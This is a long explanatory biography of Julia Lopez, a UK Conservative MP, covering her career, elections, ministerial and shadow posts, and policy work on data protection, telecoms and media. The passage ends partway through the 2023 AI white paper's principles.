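# Julia Lopez: Conservative MP, former UK digital minister and shadow technology secretary

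## Who is Julia Lopez, and how did she reach Parliament?

Julia Lopez is the Conservative Member of Parliament (MP) for Hornchurch and Upminster, at the eastern edge of London. She entered the House of Commons in June 2017 under her maiden name, Julia Dockerill. Between September 2021 and July 2024, with two breaks, she was a minister whose responsibilities included data, telecoms networks and the media. From July 2025 to August 2026 she was shadow technology secretary, which made her the Conservatives' lead spokesperson on artificial intelligence. She now covers Claire Coutinho's wider opposition brief (business, innovation, science and trade) while Coutinho is on maternity leave.

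Few MPs have worked on UK technology policy at this level in both government and opposition. Lopez's opinions may also matter if the Conservatives return to power. The opposition's senior team is supposed to act as a "government in waiting", according to *Shadow cabinet*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, and most of Labour's team kept their briefs when the party won in 2024. But a new prime minister can assign the jobs differently, so her positions are only a rough guide to what a Conservative government would do.

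### What the jobs involve

An MP represents one area of the country, called a constituency. TheyWorkForYou's *Julia Lopez*, a page on a site that tracks MPs, describes how MPs debate and vote on laws and question the government in Parliament, and take up local people's problems in their constituencies with the help of a small staff. MPs who hold no post in the government or the opposition team are called backbenchers because they sit on the benches behind those who do.

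The prime minister picks ministers from either house of Parliament. A secretary of state runs a department, a minister of state ranks next, and a parliamentary secretary ranks below that. The secretary of state gives both junior ranks their responsibilities and often delegates much more to a minister of state, according to the Institute for Government's *Government ministers*. Much of the work is dull, such as handling letters, answering questions in the Commons and steering bills through line by line. Since 2021, prime ministers have been able to grant ministers paid maternity leave, with the title "minister on leave".

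Ministers of every rank must vote for the government's agreed position or resign. Anything Lopez told the Commons as a minister was therefore government policy, and not necessarily what she would have chosen herself.

The leader of the opposition appoints shadow ministers to match the government's posts. Each one questions a particular minister and works out their party's policy in that area, but does not run a department.

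Lopez was parliamentary private secretary (PPS) to the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch. A PPS is an MP who works unpaid as an aide to a minister or, in a few cases, to a senior opposition figure. The job involves passing notes, listening to what other MPs are saying and reporting back. Any further role depends on the boss, so the title alone is poor evidence of influence. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary private secretaries* cites the former MP Gavin Barwell, who said that one minister, Greg Clark, had involved him in policy, while another, Michael Gove, had kept him to parliamentary work.

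### Cambridge, Mark Field and the Brexit notes

Lopez comes from Essex and went to local state schools before studying Social and Political Sciences at Queens' College, Cambridge. After university she moved to East London and became a researcher for Mark Field, the Conservative MP for Cities of London and Westminster, later rising to be his chief of staff. According to *Roots in Essex and East London*, the biography on her website, the job involved dealing with financial and professional firms in the City, London's financial district, running campaigns for the creative industries, and working with the Conservative Party's International Office.

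She and Field wrote two books together, *Between the Crashes* and *The Best of Times*, which she describes as books on the financial crash. By 2017 she was also writing her own book, *London in the Noughties*, a social and economic history of the capital.

Dockerill (2017) gave a gloomy account of those years in her maiden speech, as MPs call their first speech in the Commons. She said she had arrived in "deceptively sunny days", then watched from close by as the MPs' expenses scandal, the financial crisis and further scandals wore away public trust in one institution after another. She had shared in the disillusionment, she said. She later worked with European and developing countries on how they govern themselves, and concluded that other efforts to raise living standards will struggle without decent governance. That work also led her to decide, "reluctantly", that the European Union had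 lost touch with the people it claimed to represent, and she voted to leave it in the 2016 referendum.

Five months after that vote, on 28 November 2016, a photographer took a picture of her in Downing Street with an open notebook. She and Field, by then a vice-chairman of the party, had just left a meeting with Brexit officials. The government had said very little about what it wanted from the EU talks, and newspapers printed the picture the next day. A Reuters report in Fortune, *Is Britain's Brexit Strategy Really 'Have Cake and Eat It'?* (2016), identified her only as an aide to Field.

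The line that made the headlines was "What's the model? Have cake and eat it". The rest of the page was more specific:

- The EU was unlikely to offer Britain membership of its single market.
- A deal on manufacturing would be "relatively straightforward", and one on services harder.
- The government was "loath" to accept transitional arrangements.
- Britain might seek a "Canada Plus" deal. This meant something like the trade agreement that Canada and the EU had concluded a month earlier, after seven years of talks, with "more on services", in the wording that DW (2016) reported.
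- The French were likely to be the most difficult.

A government spokesman said the notes did not belong to an official or a special adviser (a minister's political appointee) and did not reflect the government's position. Greg Clark, then business secretary, told BBC radio that they did not match any conversation he had been part of. He added that having cake and eating it "would be nice" but was not the policy.

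The spokesman was right about whose notes they were. Dockerill worked for an MP, and her notes were at best a second-hand record of what somebody in the meeting thought. They proved accurate about the single market, which the UK left, but not about transition. The UK did go through a transition period, which Lopez later helped to manage as a junior minister.

### Tower Hamlets

By then she was already a councillor in the East London borough of Tower Hamlets. On 22 May 2014 she came first in the two-seat ward of St Katharine's and Wapping, with 1,278 votes. Labour won the other seat, beating her Conservative running mate by 52 votes, according to Tower Hamlets Council's *Election results for St Katharine's & Wapping*.

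She has often explained why she stood, most fully in her maiden speech. She said she had gone to a town hall meeting in the borough and seen councillors physically attack one another and issue death threats. Dockerill blamed a "divisive identity politics of race, religion and class", which in her view had bred corruption and isolation while local politicians used words like "fairness" and "community" as cover for keeping power. She said that night led her to become one of five Conservative councillors who worked with others to expose what was going on. Mace Magazine's short profile, *Julia Lopez*, reports that she named "corruption, electoral fraud and maladministration" in the borough as her reason for entering politics.

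The account of the meeting rests on Lopez's word, but a court has ruled on the electoral fraud. Lutfur Rahman, the borough's directly elected mayor, won re-election in 2014. Four petitioners challenged the result that June, and on 23 April 2015 an election court declared it void. In a later High Court judgment, Lord Justice Lloyd Jones recorded that the election court had found Rahman guilty, through his agents, of corrupt and illegal practices under election law. The ruling supports Lopez's claim that something had gone badly wrong with elections in the borough. It does not settle her political argument that identity politics was the cause.

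Julia Lopez called Tower Hamlets a "byword" for what happens when a country fails to uphold its institutions. As an MP, she again cited her time on its council when the Commons discussed trials of voter identification at polling stations, and spoke of the vulnerability of poorer, more diverse communities.

### Selection and three elections

In April 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, called an early general election. Dame Angela Watkinson, the Conservative MP for Hornchurch and Upminster, was standing down, and the local party had to find a successor within days. ConservativeHome, a news site for party members, published the shortlist of three. Shaun Bailey was a member of the London Assembly and a former adviser to David Cameron. Simon Jones was special adviser to the transport secretary, Chris Grayling, and had already stood for two parliamentary seats. The third was Dockerill, who had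 been a councillor for three years. Some local members were disappointed that Syed Kamall, who represented London in the European Parliament, was not on the list. The local party met on 26 April and chose Dockerill, six weeks before polling day.

It was a strong seat for the Conservatives, and Watkinson had won it by 13,074 votes in 2015. The area has high home ownership and, for London, many retired people. Its residents still partly identify with Essex, a point the new MP made about both the seat and herself.

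She has now won the seat three times. The votes, shares and majorities below match UK Parliament's *Julia Dockerill Elections won*, which still uses the name she first stood under.

| Election | Votes | Share | Majority | Second place | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2017 | 33,750 | 60.2% | 17,723 | Labour, 28.6% | 69.4% |
| December 2019 | 35,495 | 65.8% | 23,308 | Labour, 22.6% | 66.8% |
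| July 2024 | 15,260 | 32.5% | 1,943 | Reform UK, 28.4% | 62.2% |

(At least one online list gives a different majority for 2024. The official figure is right: 15,260 votes less Reform's 13,317 leaves 1,943.)

Her share of the vote halved between her second election and her third. Boundary changes explain almost none of the drop. They removed some streets from the constituency, but the estimate Parliament uses for comparison still puts the Conservatives' 2019 share within the new boundaries at 65.4%.

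The rest of the 2024 result, given in UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Hornchurch and Upminster*, provides most of the explanation. The Conservative share fell by 32.9 points. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party to the right of the Conservatives, took 28.4% after not standing there in 2019. Labour, which won nationally, gained only 4.7 points and came third with 27.6%.

Compared with the 2019 estimate, the Conservatives lost about 18,100 votes. Reform won about 13,300, Labour gained under 1,300, and some 4,100 fewer people voted. This suggests that a large part of Lopez's old vote went to Reform and a smaller part stayed at home, though constituency totals cannot show who switched to whom. Reform and Labour finished only 378 votes apart, and this near-even split let her hold the seat with less than a third of the vote. The Romford Recorder (2024) reported that the pollster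 YouGov had expected a close race, but with Labour in second place.

Reform's vote also had a precedent. In 2015 the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, came second in the constituency with 25.3%. In 2017, after Leave had won the referendum, UKIP's share fell by 19.1 points while the Conservatives gained 11.2 and Labour 8.5, according to UK Parliament's figures. Neither UKIP nor a successor party stood in 2019. UK Parliament's *Hornchurch and Upminster* lists five candidates that year, from the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the far-right British National Party. Lopez therefore won her two big majorities when the Conservatives had little competition on their right. Her 60% and 66% look more exceptional than her 32.5%, since Watkinson had held the seat with 49% in 2015 against a strong UKIP challenge.

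### The back benches, 2017 to 2020

She gave her maiden speech on 6 July 2017, in a debate on trade, and spent much of it complaining about pessimism over Brexit. She wanted Britain to be one of a group of open nations that cooperated on security, free trade and "international standards for the new technologies shaping our lives". She said governments should do this by agreement among themselves rather than by collective decisions through "costly and cumbersome bureaucracies". She mentioned technology only in passing, so the remark can't support much, but it does show that four years before she had a technology brief, she thought of technical standards as something for nation states to negotiate.

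Her committee work also followed from Brexit. She sat on the International Trade Committee from September 2017 to November 2019, according to UK Parliament. The cross-party committee scrutinised the trade department while Britain was trying to replace the trade deals it had held through the EU. Lopez complained in the Commons that the committee was finding it very difficult to follow progress on replacing them. She has since described her membership as work for the freedom to set an independent trade policy.

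She also sat on three committees that dealt with secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act. From April 2018 to October 2019 she was on the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, whose members come from both houses and check such rules for defects in drafting and legal authority, and on its Commons-only counterpart. From July 2018 to November 2019 she was on the European Statutory Instruments Committee. Ministers were then rewriting large amounts of EU law so it would still work in Britain after Brexit, and this committee considered which of their changes needed a proper debate. This work is closer than most backbench jobs to what a junior minister does with regulations.

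She was willing to defy her leader on Brexit, and as a backbencher she could do so without giving up a post. She voted against May's withdrawal agreement all three times it came before the Commons in early 2019. On 27 March, when MPs voted on a series of alternatives to it, she opposed holding a referendum on whatever deal emerged. She welcomed Boris Johnson's victory in that summer's leadership contest, saying he "unashamedly peddles optimism", and in October she voted for the deal he had negotiated. Her positions were consistent with the view of the EU in her maiden speech. In February 2020, two months after winning the general election, Johnson made her a junior minister in the Cabinet Office.

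## Which posts has she held since 2020, and who stood in for whom?

Johnson first appointed Lopez as a parliamentary secretary, the most junior ministerial rank, in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Her posts since then are hard to follow, mainly because prime ministers kept reorganising the departments. The digital brief belonged to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) until February 2023, when it moved to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A Labour prime minister abolished DSIT in July 2026. DCMS dropped "digital" from its name in 2023 and regained it in 2026, but kept the same initials throughout.

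The dates of her government posts below come from *Julia Lopez MP*, her official biography on the government's website. UK Parliament gives the same dates, except that it has her joining the Cabinet Office a day earlier and leaving it a day later.

| Dates | Post | Party leader | Who followed or stood in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 Feb 2020 – 15 Sept 2021 | Parliamentary Secretary, Cabinet Office | Boris Johnson | Heather Wheeler followed |
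| 16 Sept 2021 – 6 July 2022 | Minister of State for Media, Data and Digital Infrastructure, DCMS | Boris Johnson | Matt Warman followed |
| 7 Sept 2022 – 7 Feb 2023 | Same post | Liz Truss, then Rishi Sunak | Sunak split the department |
| 7 Feb – 9 May 2023 | Minister of State, DCMS (now without digital) | Rishi Sunak | John Whittingdale stood in |
| 7 March – 9 May 2023 | Minister of State, DSIT, alongside the DCMS post | Rishi Sunak | John Whittingdale stood in |
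| 9 May – 20 Dec 2023 | Minister on Leave from both departments | Rishi Sunak | She returned to both |
| 20 Dec 2023 – 5 July 2024 | Minister of State, DCMS and DSIT | Rishi Sunak | Labour took office |
| 8 July – 5 Nov 2024 | Shadow culture secretary | Rishi Sunak | Stuart Andrew followed |
| 5 Nov 2024 – 22 July 2025 | PPS to the Leader of the Opposition | Kemi Badenoch | John Glen followed |
| 22 July 2025 – 31 Aug 2026 | Shadow technology secretary | Kemi Badenoch | Badenoch divided up the brief |
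| 31 Aug 2026 – | Shadow minister of state for business, innovation, science and trade, and acting shadow secretary | Kemi Badenoch | She is standing in for Claire Coutinho |

Lopez did the job of digital minister for 735 of the 1,023 days between her arrival at DCMS and the Conservatives' defeat in July 2024. That is about two years in total, and her longest unbroken stretch was under ten months. Whether she can be credited or blamed for a digital policy of that period therefore depends on its date.

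### Resignation and return, 2022

Lopez was promoted one rank when she moved to DCMS in September 2021. She took over from John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary, and her title combined media policy, data and telecoms networks, which made sense only while one department handled all three. Some lists of her posts wrongly date the narrower titles she held after 2023 back to 2021. The combined title is correct for both of her spells in the department before it was split.

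She resigned on 6 July 2022 over Johnson's handling of the Chris Pincher affair, in a joint letter with four other ministers: Kemi Badenoch, Alex Burghart, Neil O'Brien and Lee Rowley. Pincher had resigned as the government's deputy chief whip the week before, after being accused of groping two men, and Downing Street had then changed its account of what Johnson knew about earlier complaints. Johnson announced on 7 July that he would step down.

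After Lopez resigned as digital minister in July 2022, Matt Warman held the post for the summer. He was her successor, not a stand-in, because she had left the government with no right to return to the job. Lopez backed Kemi Badenoch in the contest to succeed Boris Johnson, which Liz Truss won. Truss reappointed Lopez on 7 September, nine weeks after her resignation, and Rishi Sunak kept her on when he replaced Truss in October.

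The letter mattered more to her career than the nine weeks did. Badenoch now leads the party, and the Conservative Party's *Conservatives announce new Shadow Cabinet* (2026) lists Burghart as her deputy and O'Brien as the shadow minister in charge of developing policy. Lopez had sided with this group when it was a handful of junior ministers without jobs. That probably helped her when Badenoch later handed out posts, though it is hard to separate loyalty from ability from the outside.

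### One minister, two departments

Sunak split up DCMS on 7 February 2023, moving digital policy to DSIT and leaving culture, media and sport where they were. DSIT's purpose was to drive economic growth and make the UK a leading power in science and technology, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, an article from BCS, the professional body for computing.

Lopez at first stayed at the culture department, DCMS. Sunak added the DSIT post four weeks later, on 7 March, so her official record shows no role for most of February in the department that had taken over data and telecoms. She then held both jobs at once, under two secretaries of state. At DCMS she was responsible for media, tourism and the creative industries, and at DSIT for data and digital infrastructure. Together, the two jobs covered much the same subjects as she had handled before Sunak divided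 them between departments.

She had held the two posts together for nine weeks when her maternity leave began.

### Maternity leave and the 2021 Act

The government announced in April 2023 that Whittingdale would temporarily cover both posts. He had handled media and data until Lopez took over from him in 2021. She got both jobs back on 20 December 2023.

Lopez took her leave under the *Ministerial and other Maternity Allowances Act 2021*, which Parliament had passed in under a month. PoliticsHome reported that the government wanted the attorney general, Suella Braverman, who was heavily pregnant, to be able to take six months' paid leave without quitting the cabinet. The government also said in its *Explanatory Notes* (2021) that poor maternity support may put women off seeking high office.

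Part of the obstacle was a 1975 Act that limits how many ministers can draw a salary. If a minister took paid maternity leave, the government could not normally pay her replacement, according to the Institute for Government's *Maternity leave for ministers*.

The 2021 Act avoids this problem by moving the minister to a different office. Under section 1, the prime minister can give a pregnant minister or new mother the title of Minister on Leave, provided that she gives up her existing office and moves straight into the new one. She therefore stays in the government while somebody else can fill her old office. She receives an allowance, which JURIST's *UK government introduces maternity leave for cabinet ministers* (2021), a legal news report on the bill, put at full pay for six months. The Act also provides for some opposition office-holders. This is why Lopez's official record shows her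 leaving two posts in May 2023, holding a different title, and returning to both posts in December.

This right extended beyond the cabinet, though press reports at the time tended to describe it as a right for cabinet ministers. PoliticsHome's own figure was 115 potential beneficiaries, several times the size of a cabinet, and Lopez has never been a cabinet minister.

Ministers oversold the change. Johnson said that women had to choose between taking leave and resigning. Penny Mordaunt, the minister who took the bill through the Commons, said that it would let ministers take extended paid maternity leave for the first time. Hand (2021) objected in *Ministerial Maternity Leave*, a commentary on a constitutional law blog, that neither statement was accurate by itself. Mordaunt had told MPs when she opened the debate on the *Ministerial and other Maternity Allowances Bill* (2021) that the ministerial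 code had contained arrangements for the two junior ranks since 2019. Lopez held one of those ranks, minister of state, so she might well have had some leave without the Act, but it gave the government a clear way to pay both her and Whittingdale.

MPs complained instead that the bill did nothing for those who were not ministers. Mordaunt accepted that it was "narrow". In *Ministerial maternity leave*, an Institute for Government report, Blacklaws, Durrant and Smith (2024) later drew on the experience of seven politicians who had had a baby in office, and recommended ways to strengthen the Act.

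Lopez's own leave lasted 225 days, or just over seven months, about six weeks longer than the scheme's allowance. The payments may have stopped in November, leaving the rest of her leave unpaid, but this is a guess because her official record does not cover pay.

### From shadow culture secretary to aide, and back

The general election of July 2024 ended both of her ministerial jobs. Sunak stayed on as Conservative leader until the party chose a new one, and on 8 July he made Lopez shadow culture secretary. It was her first post in a cabinet or shadow cabinet, and she held it for four months.

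Badenoch won the leadership that autumn. In the team she named on 5 November, Stuart Andrew took over the culture brief and Lopez became Badenoch's parliamentary private secretary. The *MHP Guide to the new Shadow Cabinet* (2024), a summary by the communications firm MHP Group, lists Alan Mak as shadow technology secretary.

On paper this was a demotion, since Lopez no longer had a policy area of her own. UK Parliament omits the job from its list of her opposition posts, leaving an eight-month gap. The party seems to take the role more seriously, since its 2026 shadow cabinet announcement includes John Glen, who succeeded Lopez as Badenoch's PPS. The move did Lopez no lasting harm, as Badenoch brought her back to the front bench on 22 July 2025 as shadow technology secretary, replacing Mak.

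### The department disappears

Two days short of a year later, on 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister. Downing Street confirmed the same day that the separate science department was being abolished, as Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported. This left Lopez without a department to shadow. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary she had shadowed, left the government.

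Burnham divided DSIT's work three ways. The table shows this division, as described in the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, with the ministers named in *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) and the Conservatives who now shadow them.

| Work that DSIT used to do | New home | Minister in charge | Conservative opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh | Alex Burghart |
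| Telecoms, online safety, the Government Digital Service | DCMS | Lisa Nandy | Rebecca Paul |
| Science, innovation, emerging industries | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds | Claire Coutinho, with Lopez covering |

(The AI Security Institute is the government's body for studying the risks of advanced AI. The Government Digital Service works on modernising public services.)

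Telecoms and media are therefore back in one department, as they were when Lopez first took charge of them in 2021, but Paul now shadows them. It is less clear who shadows AI, which the Conservatives did not assign to anyone by name when they announced their new team. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which would make it Burghart's subject. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works jointly for the Cabinet Office and the business department, so Lopez still has a reason to question him.

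The government's arrangements are not much clearer. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* welcomed that many of the ministers already working on technology had kept roles, and took Narayan's seat at cabinet meetings as a sign that AI was a priority. But it found the exact split of responsibilities unclear, and warned that an upheaval on this scale unsettles officials and the businesses that deal with them. Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* (2026) complained about the time wasted in creating a department and scrapping it little more than three years later, but argued that ministers' ability and influence matter more.

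### Standing in for Coutinho

For six weeks Lopez held a shadow post with no counterpart in government. ConservativeHome listed "Julia Lopez shadowing a department that no longer exists" among three things Badenoch would have had to change anyway. The reshuffle on 31 August was much larger than those three changes. Badenoch removed Mel Stride as shadow chancellor and replaced him with Andrew Griffith, who had held the business brief. Coutinho moved from shadow energy secretary to become Griffith's deputy on the economy and took over the business brief, which now included science and innovation.

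Coutinho could not start at once because of her maternity leave, so Badenoch asked Lopez to cover. Lopez kept part of her old brief and took on trade and business, which are much bigger subjects. It was Coutinho's second maternity leave as a shadow minister. Andrew Bowie covered her energy post during the first and has now succeeded her in it. Lopez also replaced Harriett Baldwin as shadow minister of state in the business team, so she would presumably drop to that more junior post when Coutinho returns.

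Coutinho keeps the title of shadow business secretary during her leave, and the party's list of 7 September names her in that post without mentioning her leave or Lopez. A photo caption published on Lopez's website on 14 October describes her with Badenoch and "other members of the Shadow Cabinet", so she evidently still counted herself as a member. Coutinho's leave was due to last until the New Year, according to The Spectator's *Badenoch bets on a new economy team* (2026). By early December 2026 there was no sign that she had returned early, and Lopez was probably still covering for her.

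## What did she work on as a minister?

Lopez's first government job, at the Cabinet Office, covered the rules on what the state buys and from whom. Public bodies were spending around £300 billion a year on goods and services, mostly under rules that came from EU law. In December 2020 the department proposed to replace several overlapping sets of regulations with one, and to publish more about each contract. Lopez spoke for the government on procurement in the Commons but left the department before the government introduced a bill. Parliament passed the Procurement Act in October 2023, and it took effect in February 2025. Labour complained that it left room for another "VIP lane", the nickname for the most criticised part of the government's pandemic buying.

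Lopez also had to answer for the government's pandemic buying. By the end of July 2020 the government had awarded about £18 billion of pandemic contracts, more than half of it without competition. Officials had set up a priority lane for offers of protective equipment that came through ministers, MPs and senior officials. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten suppliers in the lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. The government defended the buying by saying that hospitals were running short, countries were outbidding one another, and officials chose the suppliers.

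Judges accepted only some of this. In January 2022, in a case concerning the health department, the High Court ruled that the priority lane had broken the duty to treat bidders equally, though it thought the two firms involved would probably have won contracts anyway. Another case concerned the Cabinet Office itself, which had hired Public First, a research company whose owners knew Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings. A judge found an appearance of bias in 2021, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding the next year. Neither case was about a decision by Lopez, whose role was to explain the buying to MPs.

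### Connected devices, Huawei and broadband

Her next job, at the old DCMS, was much broader. The government's description of the post, *Minister of State for Media, Data, and Digital Infrastructure*, lists media, the creative industries, telecoms, data, cyber security and digital identity.

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill fell under two of these. Lopez sat on the committee that went through it line by line in March 2022. Its first part dealt with cheap internet-connected products, such as cameras, doorbells and baby monitors, which often left the factory with the same password on every unit. Anyone who knew the password could take over thousands of them. The resulting rules require three things of manufacturers:

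- They may not use a default password that is easy to guess or common to many devices.
- They must tell people how to report a security flaw.
- They must say how long the product will receive security updates.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Consumer groups wanted a minimum period for updates, because the third rule lets a manufacturer provide updates for only a short time, as long as it says so. The second part of the bill made it easier for telecoms firms to install and share equipment on other people's land. Landowners objected that earlier changes had already cut their rents. The bill became law in December 2022, and the device rules took effect in April 2024.

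Before Lopez's appointment, in July 2020, the government had told mobile companies to stop buying 5G equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. This was expected to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. A 2021 Act gave ministers the power to enforce this against "high-risk vendors", suppliers they considered a security threat. In October 2022, a month after Lopez returned to the department, the government used that power to issue legal orders. It also gave companies eleven more months, until the end of 2023, to remove Huawei from the network core, the central part that directs traffic and checks who is connecting.

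Lopez later described herself as "the Minister overseeing the removal of high-risk vendors from the 5G core" in a March 2026 Commons speech, collected in Parallel Parliament's *UK-based Tech Companies* (2026). She said she had seen how an earlier failure to scrutinise suppliers had an economic cost as well as consequences for security. The government's own estimate supports her point about the economic cost. "Overseeing" is also a fair description of her role, since others had taken the main decision and she was on leave for most of the final year before the core deadline.

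She was also the minister responsible for Building Digital UK, the agency that pays for fast broadband and mobile coverage in places companies would not otherwise reach, according to a 2023 list of ministerial duties held by UK Parliament. Gigabit broadband, which can carry about a billion bits a second, was available to roughly half of UK homes when she took the job in September 2021 and to more than four-fifths when she left office. But companies did most of this building commercially. Virgin Media O2 alone added millions of homes in 2021 by upgrading its cable network. The agency's work in rural areas is therefore a better test of what ministers achieved than the national figure.

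### Channel 4 and BBC local radio

Lopez was media minister in April 2022, when the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, decided to sell Channel 4, a state-owned broadcaster funded by advertising. Dorries argued that a private owner could invest more as viewers and advertisers moved online. Independent producers were among the strongest opponents, because Channel 4 had to buy its programmes from outside companies and a new owner might make its own. Dorries left office that September, and her successor, Michelle Donelan, abandoned the sale in January 2023. Lopez held the media brief under both, and collective responsibility required her to support first the sale and then its cancellation.

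In October 2022 the BBC announced that its 39 local radio stations in England would share many more of their programmes, especially in the afternoons and at weekends. MPs of all parties complained that older and rural listeners would lose a local service. As media minister, Lopez could criticise the plan but not stop it, because the BBC decides for itself how to run its stations. Staff went on strike in 2023, but the BBC went ahead with most of the plan.

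### What the data protection bill would have changed

After Brexit the UK kept the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations may use personal information. Ministers wanted a looser British version. John Whittingdale launched a consultation in September 2021, just before Lopez replaced him, and the government introduced a first bill on 18 July 2022, twelve days after she had resigned. Truss's arrival as prime minister halted it that September. Lopez joined DSIT on 7 March 2023, and the next day the government withdrew the bill and introduced a very similar one (Woodhouse, 2023, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, House of Commons Library briefing).

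She opened the second reading debate, the first full Commons debate on a bill, on 17 April. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) has her speech. The GDPR was "a good standard, but it is not the gold standard", she said, and Britain should not copy whatever version came out of Brussels next. But she also promised "evolution", not revolution. Her main complaint was that a small firm had to follow some of the same rules as a billion-dollar technology company. The bill would therefore:

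- limit the duties to keep records and assess risks to organisations whose use of data was high-risk;
- drop the requirement for some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks that they follow the law;
- define scientific research more clearly, so that researchers would not have to ask for consent again each time a project changed direction.

She expected small and very small businesses to save a total of nearly £90 million a year. The UK had about 5.5 million such businesses, so the average saving would have been around £16 a year. Some firms would have saved far more, particularly any that could stop paying for a data protection officer, but most would have saved little.

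The bill would also have changed the law on automated decisions. At the time, a company could leave an important decision, such as rejecting an insurance claim, entirely to software only if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorised it, or the person had explicitly agreed. Clause 11 would have removed that restriction for most data, provided the company told the person about the decision, let them respond and challenge it, and brought in a human if they asked. Stricter conditions would have remained for sensitive information, such as health records.

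Lopez told MPs that organisations would know when they could use automated decisions responsibly and that people would know when they could ask for a human. This was accurate, but she left out that the bill would allow more of these decisions. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party made that point later in the debate. She cited a Dutch system called SyRI, which had used data such as household water use to accuse people of benefit fraud.

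Labour's Lucy Powell was more worried about work, where software already helped decide who was hired, how they were rated and sometimes whether they were dismissed. According to Streetguide's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), a fuller transcript of the debate, she said that workers can't challenge a rating if they don't know an algorithm gave it to them. The bill partly addressed this by requiring that people be notified, but only of decisions in which no human had played a "meaningful" part. It would not have covered decisions that managers made themselves after looking at the software's rating.

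Several MPs asked about "adequacy", the EU's formal finding that another country protects data well enough for it to flow there freely. Lopez said the government had kept the European Commission informed and believed the UK would keep its adequacy status. Monaghan put the legal costs of losing it at £1.6 billion. Whittingdale, by then on the back benches, thought adequacy was valuable but said its loss would not be "a complete disaster", because companies could write the necessary protections into their contracts. Lopez also dismissed fears that new powers for ministers would weaken the independence of the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and pointed out that the commissioner supported the bill.

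### Malthouse's objection and the correction

Kit Malthouse, a fellow Conservative and former minister, accepted that simpler rules might cost less to follow. But he told Lopez that businesses had only recently trained their staff in the GDPR, and that even "a modest amount of tinkering" would mean retraining them all. In many small firms, he said, the person in charge of data did that job part-time alongside another. He warned that she could create "a whole new industry" of compliance training.

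Lopez replied that the government was well aware of the risk. She said that a small business that complied with the GDPR would continue to comply under the new regime, and that the bill would simply give it more choice about how to do so, for instance by letting it operate without a data protection officer.

That was wrong, and the government corrected it ten days later. Parallel Parliament's *Science, Innovation and Technology* (2023) prints both versions. In the corrected answer, the government said that a compliant business would remain compliant "except for a small number of minor new requirements", such as a process for handling data protection complaints.

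The new duties were small, and there is no sign that Lopez meant to mislead anyone. But the mistake concerned Malthouse's main objection. Her original answer meant that a firm happy with its current arrangements could ignore the bill. The correction meant that every firm would have to find out what was new and act on it, which was roughly what he had said. The average saving was about £16 a year, so even an hour of a small employer's time could cancel out the first year's benefit.

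### How the bill fell, and what came back

Lopez made her main public contribution to the bill's passage at its second reading. Parliament's records list her as a member of the bill's committee from 3 to 9 May 2023, but she was already on leave when it first sat on 10 May. Whittingdale took over and opposed Labour's amendments, none of which passed. One group of amendments would have extended the safeguards on automated decisions to people affected by an algorithm that had learned from other people's data. The bill finished in the Commons in November and had its second reading in the Lords on 19 December, the day before Lopez returned.

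By then the bill had also grown to include late amendments from the welfare department, which would have let officials obtain information about benefit claimants' bank accounts. When Sunak called an election for July 2024, Parliament had until 24 May to finish its remaining bills, and this one ran out of time. *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls ahead of the UK General Election* (2024), a note by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, attributed the failure to disagreement in the Lords over the welfare amendments. Few other issues were left to settle, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2024), and the Lords had been due to resume work on the bill on 10 June. The election date and the other department's amendments probably contributed more to the bill's failure than anything in Lopez's speech.

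Labour introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill that October, which kept much of the earlier bill and became law in 2025. Clifford Chance's *UK data reform resurrected* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two bills, found more overlap than many commentators had expected. It suggested that most of the omissions were meant to protect the UK's adequacy status.

| Proposal in the Conservative bill | What Labour did |
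| --- | --- |
| Allow more automated decisions, with safeguards | Kept |
| Require organisations to have a complaints process | Kept |
| Define scientific research more broadly | Kept |
| Drop consent for some low-risk cookies | Kept |
| Abolish data protection officers | Dropped |
| Limit record-keeping to high-risk uses | Dropped |
| Let ministers set the regulator's priorities | Dropped |
| Give officials access to claimants' bank data | Left out of this bill |

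Most of the data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), and the complaints duty followed on 19 June. Small firms therefore gained the extra task Lopez's correction had added, but not the relief from data protection officers she had offered in the same answer.

The looser rules on automated decisions are also law. *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public*, a statement by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, criticised Labour for reusing so much of the Conservative bill and giving companies more power to use such decisions. The Commission renewed the UK's adequacy status in December 2025, but it assessed Labour's milder version, so the renewal cannot show whether Lopez was right that her own bill would have passed the assessment.

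### Who was the AI minister?

On 29 March 2023, three weeks after Lopez joined DSIT, the department published its white paper, a formal statement of policy, on regulating AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own field, because the risk depends on the use. A chatbot that summarises a long article is much less dangerous than the same chatbot giving medical advice. Five principles would guide them:

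- **Safety, security and robustness:** systems should work reliably and resist attack.
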